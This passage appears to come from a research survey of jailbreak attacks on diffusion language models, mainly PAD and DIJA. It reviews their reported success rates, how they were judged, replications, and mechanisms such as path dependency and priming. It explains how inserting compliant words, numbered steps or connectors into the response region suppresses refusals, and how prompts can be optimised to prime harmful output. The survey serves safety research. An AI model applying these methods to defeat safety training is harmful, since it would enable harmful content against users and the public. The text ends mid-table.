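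Keyword matching can also undercount harmful answers. Wen and colleagues' phrase list includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer that ends with a legal warning counts as a refusal. This may be why MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, the version of MMaDA fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, scored 25% by keyword matching but 33% by the evaluator on JailbreakBench's direct requests.

Even the more careful measures can rank two attacks differently. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o gave an older prompt-based attack a higher average harmfulness score than DIJA (4.5 versus 4.1), but the HarmBench evaluator counted more of DIJA's responses as successes (55.5% versus 34.2%).

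Wen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people who scored 100 DIJA responses using the same instructions. Counting grades of 3 or more as harmful, GPT-4o agreed with one person on 94% of responses and with the other on 93%, while the two people agreed with each other on 96%. This is good support for the harmfulness score, but the check did not cover the evaluators used to calculate the success rates. It also used a cutoff of 3, although Wen and colleagues elsewhere define a successful jailbreak as a grade of 5.

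### PAD's reported results

Zhang and colleagues tested PAD on requests from AdvBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. They tried four sets of connectors on each of four models. The averages below are over those four sets.

| Model | Direct request | PAD, weakest set | PAD, average | PAD, best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 6% | 18% | 56% | 86% |
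| MMaDA-8B-Base | 58% | 58% | 74% | 91% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 48% | 76% | 83% | 97% |

The PAD paper's headline figure of 97% comes from the best set on the most vulnerable model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across an attack's settings, citing an older attack whose success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when one setting changed. An attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works, so PAD's best figure is the better guide to risk. The average is more useful for judging whether sequence words in general have this effect, and the evidence for that is weaker. The same set did best on all four models, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

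Two of the four are base models, which have not been fine-tuned to act as assistants. LLaDA-8B-Base scored 0% on direct requests, but base models often fail to answer any question, so the score probably reflects a lack of usable answers more than refusals. PAD's 90% on that model is therefore weak evidence that the attack defeats safety training. The results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct are more relevant.

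Zhang and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, but some of their percentages suggest small samples. In the test that varied the number of connectors, 87.10% and 77.42% match 27 and 24 successes out of 31, and 68.97% and 93.10% match 20 and 27 out of 29. If those runs had about 30 requests each, a rate of 86% would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the difference between 87.1% with one connector and 86.1% with more would be less than one response. The gap between 6% for direct requests and 86% for PAD is far too large for a small sample to explain.

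Zhang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the successful responses, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. PAD's responses scored between about 6 and 14, lower than those of most other attacks, and they take this as a sign of fluency. But repetitive text is also easy to predict, so low perplexity does not rule out the repeated tokens that PAD sometimes produces. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checks for broken responses more directly, by separately reporting the share that are empty, repeat a token more than three times or contain stray symbols. It also averages the success rates from two judges.

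### DIJA's reported results

Each cell below gives the result for direct requests, then the result for DIJA with the smaller of its two helper models.

| Model | HarmBench, keyword | HarmBench, evaluator | JailbreakBench, evaluator | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 49.8% → 96.3% | 17.7% → 55.5% | 0% → 81% | 13.4 → 60.8 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 48.8% → 95.8% | 16.7% → 56.8% | 1% → 79% | 14.0 → 61.8 |
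| Dream-7B | 2.8% → 98.3% | 0.0% → 57.5% | 0% → 90% | 0.1 → 49.8 |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 87.3% → 97.5% | 29.0% → 46.8% | 33% → 79% | 30.0 → 43.0 |

DIJA works almost every time when measured by keyword matching, but only about half the time on HarmBench and about four times in five on JailbreakBench when measured by the evaluators. With GPT-4o as the helper, the evaluator's figures on HarmBench rose by 0.5 to 4.5 points.

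The two benchmarks use different requests and different evaluators, so the table cannot show which accounts for the gap. The requests clearly matter, since LLaDA-8B-Instruct answered about half of HarmBench's direct requests without a refusal phrase, but none of JailbreakBench's. Many HarmBench requests seem not to trigger LLaDA's refusal behaviour, and the evaluator did not count most of its answers to them as harmful.

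Results for direct requests also vary between research groups. He and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B-Instruct complied with 15% of direct requests on JailbreakBench, though they used shorter responses than Wen and colleagues had used for their baseline attacks. On HarmBench they found 22%, close to Wen and colleagues' 17.7%. The DIJA paper's average harmfulness score of 2.8 for Dream-7B on direct HarmBench requests looks like a mistake, because the model refused nearly all of them and He and colleagues measured 1.17.

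### Do the results hold up in other hands?

In September 2025, Li and colleagues ran both attacks on AdvBench's roughly 500 requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DIJA succeeded in 97.9% to 99.2% of cases on the four models, and PAD in 87.7% to 99.2%. The DIJA result is an independent replication, but the PAD result is less so because four of PAD's seven developers also worked on Li and colleagues' paper.

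In *MaskForge*, a separate group (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared both attacks with its own. The group used the original code with its recommended settings wherever these were available. Its judge was Qwen3-235B, which is thought to be much larger than GPT-4o-mini, and it followed HarmBench's instructions on every benchmark. The next table gives the results for PAD.

| Source | Requests | Judge | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B |
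|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvBench, number not stated | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench, about 500 | GPT-4o-mini | 93.65% | 99.23% |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench, 200 of the responses | people | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench, about 500 | Llama Guard 3 | 86.54% | 70.38% |
| Ma and colleagues | AdvBench, 100 | Qwen3-235B | 56.0% | 64.0% |
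| Li and colleagues | HarmBench | HarmBench evaluator | 50.37% | 0.00% |
| Ma and colleagues | HarmBench, 200 | Qwen3-235B | 52.7% | 54.7% |

Li and colleagues treat the human judgements as the gold standard, but the reviewers decided only whether the model had tried to refuse. A response that accepted the request and then gave vague or useless information would count as a successful attack. The 91.5% and 90.0% figures are good evidence that PAD suppresses refusals, but they do not show that nine in ten responses would help someone do harm.

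GPT-4o-mini had stricter instructions, under which irrelevant filler counted as safe, so it should have found fewer successes than the human reviewers. On Dream, it found about nine percentage points more. With a sample of 200, chance is unlikely to explain this, so GPT-4o-mini probably overcounted on that model. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o-mini on LLaDA but gave a figure 29 points lower on Dream. Many of Dream's responses may appear to comply but contain little that Llama Guard classifies as dangerous.

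Ma and colleagues' AdvBench figures are lower still, including those for DIJA, which scored 55% to 63% on the four models that Li and colleagues had tested. The judge probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues told their judge to choose between refusal and compliance, and to count even a partial attempt to fulfil the request as compliance. But each group generated its own responses and used a different number of requests, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the difference is due to the judge. Ma and colleagues also had some incentive to report low figures for rival attacks, although on HarmBench their result for DIJA on LLaDA was 75.8%, 20 points higher than DIJA's own developers reported.

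These results suggest that, on LLaDA, PAD prevents a refusal in about nine cases out of ten and produces clearly harmful text in between half and nine-tenths of cases. Running several judges on the same set of responses would narrow that range and take little effort.

### The zero for Dream on HarmBench

PAD succeeded against Dream in 99.23% of cases on AdvBench but in none on HarmBench. The zero doesn't fit with the rest of the table, and Li and colleagues don't explain it.

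The change of judge cannot fully explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also scored both sets of responses with the same evaluator, StrongREJECT's, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Dream's score fell from 0.63 on AdvBench to 0.03 on HarmBench, and LLaDA's from 0.71 to 0.35. Dream's responses to HarmBench must therefore have been almost harmless.

It also seems unlikely that Dream resists PAD on HarmBench's requests in particular. Ma and colleagues measured 54.7% for Dream on HarmBench's standard requests, and their figure for LLaDA is within three points of Li and colleagues'. A fault in Li and colleagues' Dream run seems the likeliest explanation. For instance, the fixed text may never have reached the response region, or the model may have produced unusable output. Someone would need to check the responses to confirm this guess. Until then, the zero is poor evidence that Dream can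 resist PAD.

### Dream and the limits of ordinary safety tests

Dream is the safest of the four models on ordinary tests. It refused nearly all direct requests on all three of Wen and colleagues' benchmarks. Li and colleagues tried WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, which succeeded in 3.3% of cases on Dream, 24.0% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 27.4% on LLaDA-1.5 and 72.8% on MMaDA. The strongest attack that He and colleagues tested uses only the prompt, and its success rate on HarmBench was 78% against LLaDA-8B-Instruct but 14% against Dream.

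Dream loses this advantage once the response region contains fixed text. DIJA's success rate against it on JailbreakBench is 90%, the highest of the four models. On HarmBench, the evaluator's figures for the best and worst models differ by 29 points for direct requests and by 11 points under DIJA, with Dream now at the vulnerable end. MMaDA has the lowest figure under DIJA, although it refuses least. This may be because it writes poorer answers, since a response has to be competent to count as harmful.

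Ordinary safety tests start every response from a row of masks, and Dream has learned to refuse from that starting point. Its scores are therefore very weak evidence of what it does when part of an answer is already in place. A high refusal rate does not imply weakness under attack either. LLaDA-MoE-7B also refuses nearly all direct requests, and Bach and colleagues found that it mostly keeps refusing under PAD. Developers need to test a model with text in the response region to find out whether it will keep refusing.

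### Why do the model families differ?

Li and colleagues suggest that Dream refuses well because it inherited some safety behaviour from Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model it was built from. This is plausible, but results in the DIJA paper suggest it can't be the full explanation. Dream-Coder, a programming model from the same family, also began as an autoregressive model, yet it complied with 30.8% of direct HarmBench requests, against 0.0% for Dream. The later fine-tuning must therefore matter a great deal.

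For MMaDA, they blame a "safety tax", meaning that training for long chains of reasoning made the model more helpful and less inclined to refuse. But in Zhang and colleagues' figures, the version with reasoning training complied with fewer direct requests (48%) than the base version without it (58%). The samples are small, so the two rates may not really differ, but there is no sign that reasoning training made the model more compliant. MMaDA may never have learned to refuse reliably.

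The most encouraging result comes from a newer model. Ma and colleagues included LLaDA 2.0-mini, a small member of the LLaDA2.0 family, and both attacks did much worse on it:

| Benchmark | Direct request | PAD | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19.1% | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 20.8% | 32.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 8.0% | 29.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% |

On HarmBench, DIJA did barely better against LLaDA 2.0-mini than asking directly. Ma and colleagues think that newer training has closed the gaps these attacks used, though they did not test this. PAD's success rate on AdvBench was only 9%, but its average harmfulness score was still 2.96 out of 5, so the model often engaged with the request to some extent without giving a response that the judge called unsafe. Ma and colleagues' own automated search for such attacks had an average success rate of 79.3%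 across five models and did about as well on LLaDA 2.0-mini as on the others, so the newer model resists PAD and DIJA but not in-place prompting in general.

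## Why do tokens fixed early decide the rest of the response?

A diffusion language model predicts each missing token from everything already in the sequence. Once decoding commits a token, it stays there and influences every later prediction. The finished response therefore depends on which tokens were fixed first, as well as on the request. Li and colleagues call this "Denoising-path Dependence"; a simpler name is path dependency.

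In symbols, each later prediction has the form $p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y^{(n-1)})$, and the row $y^{(n-1)}$ always contains the committed token $y_j$.

An early token affects more of the response than a late one. If the model fills 128 positions one at a time, the token from step 1 is context for the other 127, and the token from step 100 is context for only 28. Early tokens also have more influence on the next predictions, because the row contains little other text at that point. An attacker's text is in the row before step 1, so it is context for every token the model writes.

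Path dependency favours whichever kind of text is fixed first, harmful or safe, so an early apology also constrains the rest of the response. He et al. found that when attackers use jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models, denoising tends to suppress unsafe text step by step, although this protection fails in some contexts.

### Why harmless words can outweigh a refusal

Suppose the garden centre's assistant has a 90% chance of refusing the question about bread, and that a numbered step appears in half of its compliant answers but only 0.5% of its refusals. These figures are invented, but the large gap between the last two is realistic because refusals rarely contain numbered steps.

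Out of 10,000 responses, 9,000 would be refusals and 1,000 would be compliant. A numbered step would appear in 45 of the refusals and 500 of the compliant answers. So if all we know about a response is that it contains a numbered step, the chance that it is compliant is 500 out of 545, or about 92%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

$$P(\text{comply}\mid\text{step}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.1\times 0.5 + 0.9\times 0.005} \approx 0.92.$$

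The odds of compliance start at 1 to 9. A numbered step is 100 times as common in compliant answers as in refusals, so its presence multiplies the odds by 100, giving odds of 100 to 9.

In this calculation, a word's effect depends only on the ratio between its frequency in compliant answers and its frequency in refusals, not on how harmful it is. The word "bread" might appear in 80% of recipes and in 60% of refusals, because a refusal often names what it is refusing. Fixing "bread" in the response would raise the chance of compliance only from 10% to about 13%. A harmless numbered step is far more useful to an attacker than a word from the forbidden subject.

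The customer wrote the numbered step, so it isn't evidence that the assistant was going to comply, though it would be if the assistant had written it. But the model's only inputs are the request and the row of tokens, and neither records who wrote each token. In fine-tuning, the visible part of a response always came from the correct answer, so the model treats the customer's step as if it did too.

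Further numbered steps raise the chance of compliance by less. Suppose that, among responses that already contain one numbered step, a second appears in 90% of compliant answers and half of refusals. The second step then multiplies the odds of compliance by only 1.8, raising the chance from 92% to 95%. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that one connector did about as well as several on LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

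A language model learns to approximate the probability of a missing token given the visible ones. To the extent that it succeeds, its predictions are consistent with Bayes' rule, although it does not literally apply the rule. But a refusal with a numbered step in the middle is rare in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) ran a test close to this example in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*. They gave LLaDA-8B-Instruct a harmful request, placed one word in the middle of an otherwise masked response, and added up the probability the model gave to nine refusal phrases. Words that express agreement or mark a sequence lowered this total substantially. Words from the harmful subject did not consistently lower it, probably because they also appear in refusals that explain why the model won't help.

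Some words unrelated to the request, including the names of a fruit and a sport, also made refusal less likely. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that such words rarely appear in refusals. This is consistent with *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which found that refusals are much more alike than compliant answers. On requests from StrongREJECT, 97% of LLaDA's safe responses followed the same apologetic formula, so almost any word outside that formula is some evidence against a refusal. The single-word test used only one request, and the ranking of individual words may not hold for other requests.

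### Forcing a word into the response

Li and colleagues tested path dependency by fixing words in LLaDA-8B-Instruct's response and letting the model write the rest. The response had 128 positions in a single block, which the model filled in 64 steps, two tokens at a time.

Fixing a short compliant opening raised the attack success rate by 76.9 percentage points on plainly harmful requests from AdvBench. Fixing the word "Sorry" in the first position lowered the success rate by 24.3 points on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, which the model often answers. Dream reportedly behaves similarly.

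The two figures do not show that agreement has three times the effect of an apology, because the researchers used different requests for each and a success rate cannot fall below zero. The 24.3-point drop is also hard to interpret because it is larger than the 23.95% success rate reported for WildJailbreak against LLaDA elsewhere in the same paper. The insertion test must have started from a higher rate, perhaps because it used a different sample of requests.

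In tests that forced "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, earlier insertion reduced the success rate more. Inserting it early lowered the rate by about 22.6 points more than inserting it midway.

The word and its position were the same each time, so the difference must come from the timing of the apology. By step 32, the model has already fixed 62 of its 128 tokens. For the garden centre's assistant, this would be like adding "Sorry" above a half-written recipe. Fewer tokens remain for the apology to influence, and the existing text makes a recipe the most likely continuation. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but both are part of path dependency.

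Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in which the word had to come from the model. At a chosen step, they looked for a position where "sorry" or "can't" was already the most probable token and committed it. They used four models and 100 harmful requests, some of them with DIJA's fixed text. On the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, committing the word in the earliest steps lowered the attack success rate, but the benefit gradually disappeared when the word was committed after step 8.

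Part of this decline may come from the experiment's design. The researchers inserted a refusal word only if the model favoured one somewhere in the response at the chosen step. Refusal words probably become less common as a harmful answer takes shape, so the late tests may have included fewer insertions. Wang and colleagues report the same trend on the fine-tuned models, but the evidence is thin. In their main results, those models gave unsafe answers to only about 3% to 5% of such requests on average, so the trend among 100 requests may depend on a few responses.

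### Does it matter where the token stands?

Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion language model can fix a token near the end of the response in its first step, so researchers can test the effects of timing and position separately.

Wang and colleagues kept the timing the same and varied the position, fixing a short phrase at one of five places in a 128-token response before decoding began. The fine-tuned models received a phrase that agreed to the request and announced some steps, while the base models, which comply with most harmful requests, received a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT's requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

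| Place of the phrase | LLaDA-8B-Instruct, agreement | Dream-7B, agreement | LLaDA-8B-Base, refusal | Dream-7B base version, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.29% | 1.92% | 86.26% | 66.45% |
| Start | 93.93% | 74.12% | 7.67% | 10.86% |
| One eighth of the way in | 71.88% | 31.63% | 16.61% | 24.60% |
| One quarter | 51.12% | 20.45% | 35.14% | 35.78% |
| Halfway | 38.34% | 5.11% | 35.46% | 48.56% |
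| Three quarters | 29.71% | 5.11% | 41.85% | 60.38% |

On LLaDA, the phrase of agreement had a large effect even when it was placed three quarters of the way through the response. The model could have refused in the space before the phrase, but it still gave an unsafe answer in 29.71% of cases. Fixing a token early therefore influences the rest of the response, whatever the token's position.

However, the phrase's position also matters a great deal. Moving it from the start to the middle cut the success rate on LLaDA by more than half. On Dream, a phrase in the middle raised the rate by only about three percentage points over asking directly. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixing tokens early has a substantial effect regardless of position, which holds for LLaDA but is too strong for Dream.

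In one sample output, LLaDA's response starts with a refusal, continues up to the fixed phrase, and then complies. This suggests that position matters because a phrase in the middle leaves room for a refusal before it, while a compliant phrase at the start takes the place where LLaDA nearly always puts its apology. The sample also shows that a response can contain both a refusal and a harmful answer, each fitting the text closest to it.

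PAD and DIJA spread their fixed text across the response, which leaves less room for a separate refusal. This may be why they succeed so often on Dream when a single phrase fixed in the middle does not.

### How refusal words get lost within a step

Path dependency concerns what happens after the model commits a token. Li and colleagues also studied how the decoding procedure chooses which tokens to commit. They argue that the usual rule, which keeps the most confident predictions, can discard a refusal before it has any influence.

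An analysis of LLaDA covered the first three denoising steps and the first eight positions of the response, using five examples of each type of request. For disguised harmful requests, the model's deeper layers gave high probabilities to refusal words at some positions and compliance words at others in the same pass. The procedure then had to choose between them.

Suppose the garden centre's assistant predicts "Sorry" for position one with a confidence of 0.41 and "flour" for position nine with a confidence of 0.58. If it commits one token per step, it keeps "flour" and masks position one again. In the next step, having "flour" in the context makes "Sorry" less probable. Path dependency thus magnifies the small difference in confidence that led the selection rule to keep "flour" first.

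To test the role of the rule, Li and colleagues instead chose at random which tokens to keep. The success rate of WildJailbreak on LLaDA fell, but it is unclear by how much. The difference is given as about 10.3% in their introduction, while a later table shows a drop from 23.95% to 20.65%. The success rate also fell on the other diffusion models they tested, and the text became less fluent.

This bias explains little of in-place prompting's success on LLaDA. With random selection, PAD's success rate fell only from 93.65% to 88.65%, and DIJA's from 98.65% to 95.96%. The attacker's text doesn't need to be selected because it is in the sequence from the start. DIJA's success rate fell further on Dream, from 99.23% to 79.23%, so the selection rule seems to contribute more there.

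Wang and colleagues found further evidence that models often predict refusal tokens before they comply. They listed tokens typical of refusals and checked whether any was ever the model's top prediction in the first 16 positions. This happened in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses and 96% of Dream's. But LLaDA committed such a token in only 4.1% of its unsafe responses, compared with 98% of its safe ones.

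The difference in commitments is partly a matter of definition, since a response that commits "sorry" is usually a refusal. The 98% figure for unsafe responses is more interesting, but it may be inflated because Dream's list includes "information" and "really", which could easily appear in a compliant answer.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many consecutive steps the refusal tokens kept a meaningful share of the probability before the model committed to a token. On LLaDA, the average was 21.3 steps in safe responses and 7.4 in unsafe ones. Most unsafe responses begin with a tendency to refuse, but it fades before the decoding procedure fixes any refusal tokens.

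### The priming vulnerability

PAD and DIJA depend on which words their developers chose and where they put them. Yamabe and Sakuma wanted a more controlled measure of how easily text in the sequence can divert a model. They use "priming vulnerability" to mean a safety-trained model's tendency to continue towards a harmful response once tokens that support the request appear at an intermediate denoising step.

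The experiment used a harmful answer to each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, written by a model without safety training. Decoding ran as usual, with 128 positions and 128 steps, until a chosen step. At that step, the harmful answer replaced the model's predicted response, and the remasking rule hid most of that answer. This left one token visible after a replacement at step 1 and 16 tokens after a replacement at step 16. The model filled in the rest without further interference, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows averages over three runs.

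| Step of the replacement | Visible tokens from the harmful answer | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA-8B-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 17.3% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 44.0% | 35.0% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 68.7% | 62.0% | 94.7% |
| 16 | 16 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 98.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

Even a single token raised the success rate on LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 2.0% to 17.3% (Yamabe and Sakuma give 21% in their text). The rate was 15.0% when judged by Llama Guard 3 and 19.0% by keyword matching, so the finding does not depend on one judge. The remasking rule chose the token at random, so in many cases it must have been a comma or a word like "the", which would probably have little effect. A well-chosen token should therefore do better than the average.

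Yamabe and Sakuma's success rate rises with later replacements, but those replacements also insert more tokens and erase whatever the model had committed up to that point, including any refusal. The rise therefore reflects the number of harmful tokens more than their timing, and is weak evidence against Li and colleagues' finding that early insertions matter most. A test of timing alone would insert one token at step 32 and leave the rest of the row unchanged.

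The highest figures also need some caution. After a replacement at step 32, a quarter of the response comes from the harmful answer, so the judge's scores may partly reflect text that the tested model did not write. This is not a concern when the replacement leaves only one token of the harmful answer.

Yamabe and Sakuma found that four visible tokens from the harmful answer brought the probability of a refusal phrase close to zero. Yet with four tokens, LLaDA-8B-Instruct gave a harmful response in only 44.0% of cases. A model that does not refuse can still write something vague, irrelevant or harmless.

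They also showed that an attacker can prime a model without touching the response region. They optimised extra text in the prompt so that the model's first-step predictions would match a harmful answer, and this succeeded in 58.0% of cases on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Optimising an estimate over many partly masked sequences instead succeeded in 20.0%. The gap fits the idea that the first step steers the rest, but the first-step target is also much easier to calculate precisely, which could explain part of the difference.

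Yamabe and Sakuma trace the vulnerability to safety training that always starts from a row of masks. Such training lowers the probability of a harmful response from the empty row $y^{(0)}$. An attacker starts from a row $y^{(t)}$ that already contains supporting tokens, where

$$P_\theta(\text{harmful}\mid x, y^{(t)}) > P_\theta(\text{harmful}\mid x, y^{(0)}).$$

The left-hand side can stay at an unsafe level even when training lowers the right-hand side. In the example with Bayes' rule, suppose that more training raised the assistant's inclination to refuse from 90% to 99%. Compliance would be only 1% in a test with an empty response region, but still about 50% after a numbered step. To address this, Yamabe and Sakuma train the model on rows that already contain harmful tokens.

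### Is permanence the cause?

In standard decoding, a committed token cannot change, and the model also fits its other predictions to that token. Either could cause path dependency. If permanence is the main cause, a model that can revise its own text should be able to escape an attack. Revision would help much less if the main cause is the influence of committed tokens on other predictions, because the model might leave those tokens unchanged even when it can revise them.

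DiffusionGemma starts from a row of noise tokens instead of masks, and it can overwrite any position during decoding. This let participants in a two-day hackathon in 2026 compare two ways of inserting text. They either held the inserted tokens in place throughout decoding, or inserted them once before the first step and let the model overwrite them.

When the inserted text was only a compliant opening, letting the model revise it removed most of the attack's effect, presumably because the model replaced the opening. When the participants also inserted text in the middle and at the end, the average harm score stayed much closer to the score when the text was fixed. In some cases, the model wrote a refusal over the inserted text within a few steps and then answered the harmful request anyway.

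These experiments were small, covering 60 requests from StrongREJECT with one run per request in each condition. The participants picked the most detailed examples by hand. A second grader ranked the conditions in the same order as the first but gave different scores. The idea that the first step sets the direction even when the model later overwrites the text came from only a few cases. The results give reason to doubt that permanence explains everything, but they can't show how much it explains.

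A model could plausibly keep text even when it is free to change it. In the garden centre example, a numbered step would look out of place in a refusal. But once the step is in the row, the most likely response is a recipe, where the step fits well. The surrounding predictions then make the step more likely to stay. When text is placed in several positions, each piece also makes the others more likely to stay, which may be why a lone opening was easier to discard.

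The inserted text can also influence the response after the model overwrites it. By then, other positions may hold words that the model chose because of that text, and those words serve as context for the rest of the response.

Another of the hackathon's results suggests that context influences the response. When the participants inserted instructions that named a harmless subject, such as sourdough, instead of the harmful one, the attack became much less effective. They took this to mean that a step-by-step format is not enough on its own. But the inserted text also gave the model a harmless subject to write about, so the result does not show how well the format would work without one.

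The experiments on LLaDA and Dream support the same view. Every inserted token in them is permanent, yet some of PAD's four sets of connectors worked far better than others, and the success rate of Wang and colleagues' phrase on Dream ranged from 74.12% to 5.11% depending on its position. Permanence can't explain these differences. They probably depend on how strongly the inserted words affect the predictions around them.

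A permanent token can lose some of its influence. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* reports a test on LLaDA that scored each committed token by how closely the model's internal representation of it matched a pattern typical of harmful content. The token is fixed, but the model recomputes its representation at every step, so its score can change. Of the tokens that looked risky when the model committed them, 80% still looked risky 32 steps later in successful jailbreaks, compared with 64% in failed ones. Risky tokens therefore tend to stay risky, but the surrounding text can change what they mean. For example, "oven" has a different role in a recipe than in a refusal such as "I can't give advice about ovens". The failed jailbreaks also show that a response can contain many risky tokens and still turn out safe.

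This evidence suggests that fixed tokens influence the rest of the response mainly by serving as context, while their permanence prevents the model from removing them. Permanence seems to matter most when the attacker has fixed text in only one place, since being able to revise helped DiffusionGemma most in that case. Letting a model revise its text could also make it less safe. Singh points out in *Re-Mask and Redirect* that safety training relies on committed tokens being permanent, so a procedure that can erase an attacker's words may also be able to erase a refusal.

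## How does this differ from forcing the opening words of an ordinary language model?

An attacker can also write part of an autoregressive model's answer. Prefilling means fixing the opening words of the answer and letting the model continue. With $x$ for the request and $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k$ for the attacker's words, the model draws its first free token from

$$p(y_{k+1}\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k)$$

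and carries on from there. If the garden centre's assistant were an autoregressive model and a customer could make its answer begin "To bake a loaf, first", the most likely continuation would be a recipe. A sceptic could therefore say that PAD and DIJA are an old attack on a new kind of model.

### Shallow alignment

The objection draws on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an autoregressive model's response. They called this shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made the base model's answers begin with a refusal phrase, that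 figure fell to as little as 2.1%. Most of the benefit of safety training could therefore come from a few opening words.

They also compared the two versions token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The versions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. To see why this leaves a weakness, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

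$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1).$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor without changing the second. If an attacker supplies $h_1$, the attack's success then depends only on the second factor. When the attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1%, and with forty tokens it was 57.0%.

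Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals have no natural reason to put one after a harmful opening, and a model that always starts by refusing almost never produces such an opening during reinforcement learning. Yamabe and Sakuma explain the problem in diffusion models in much the same way, saying that safety training covers only responses that start as a row of masks.

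Newer autoregressive models are still vulnerable to forced openings. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 models. On five of the six large models they examined most closely, the best kind succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. They allowed five attempts per request, which raises the rates, but counted an attempt as successful only if two judges both found the answer harmful. On the sixth model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general-purpose opening succeeded on about 32% of requests, although an opening tailored to the model reached 54.8%.

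Researchers have made some progress in training models to resist forced openings. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of these attacks on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the alignment of current models as shallow, and *J-Anchor* (November 2026) proposed another defence against forced openings.

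Diffusion language models have a similar weakness. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated the token-by-token comparison on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, filling in harmful answers from left to right, by confidence and in random order. In all three orders, the safety-trained models differed strongly from the base model in the earliest steps, but the difference shrank quickly. It probably shrank because more of the harmful answer was visible at each step. The effect is not tied to the opening words, since in random order the earliest steps can fill positions anywhere in the response.

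The sceptic therefore seems to be right about the underlying cause. In both kinds of model, safety training covers the start of generation well and the later stages poorly.

### Does the order of filling matter?

Prefilling lets an attacker control only the beginning of a response, and the model then continues in reading order. In a diffusion language model, an attacker can fix text anywhere in the response, the model can fill in the rest in any order, and later positions influence earlier ones.

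A diffusion language model's ability to fill positions in any order matters little here. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, recorded where LLaDA-8B-Instruct placed its new tokens as it filled 128 positions in 32 steps. The average position rose almost linearly for both harmless and harmful requests, so the model wrote roughly from left to right. Decoding in blocks would produce part of this pattern by itself.

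Jeung and colleagues tested this more directly by running DIJA with five filling orders. Its success rate on LLaDA-8B-Instruct ranged from 76.9% to 84.4%, with 81.3% for strict left-to-right filling. On Dream, left-to-right filling gave the highest rate of the five, 87.5%. DIJA therefore doesn't need a free filling order. Even when a diffusion model fills its masks from left to right, it attends to the attacker's text later in the sequence, which an autoregressive model could not do.

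The evidence on position is less consistent. Xie and colleagues fixed a phrase at the start of LLaDA's response or at one of four later positions, up to the 160th token, for 100 requests from AdvBench. The attack worked better the later the phrase appeared, and they concluded that the middle of a response matters more for safety than its beginning. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a phrase at the start worked best on the same model.

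The wording probably explains the conflict. Xie and colleagues used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a further step in the middle, so both position and wording changed. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase throughout, so their result is better evidence of the effect of position.

Xie and colleagues also tested how well an attacker can control the middle of a response through the prompt alone. They searched for additions to the prompt that would make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase at a given position. This succeeded for 33% of requests at the first position and 2% at the thirtieth. Directly asking the model to put a phrase at a given position did not work either. The middle of a response is thus hard to control through the prompt, whereas in-place prompting lets an attacker insert text there directly.

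### PAD against a forced opening

Zhang and colleagues compared PAD with a baseline that fixes only a short, generic phrase of agreement at the start of the response. The averages for PAD cover its four sets of connectors.

| Model | Direct request | Forced opening | PAD, average | PAD, best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
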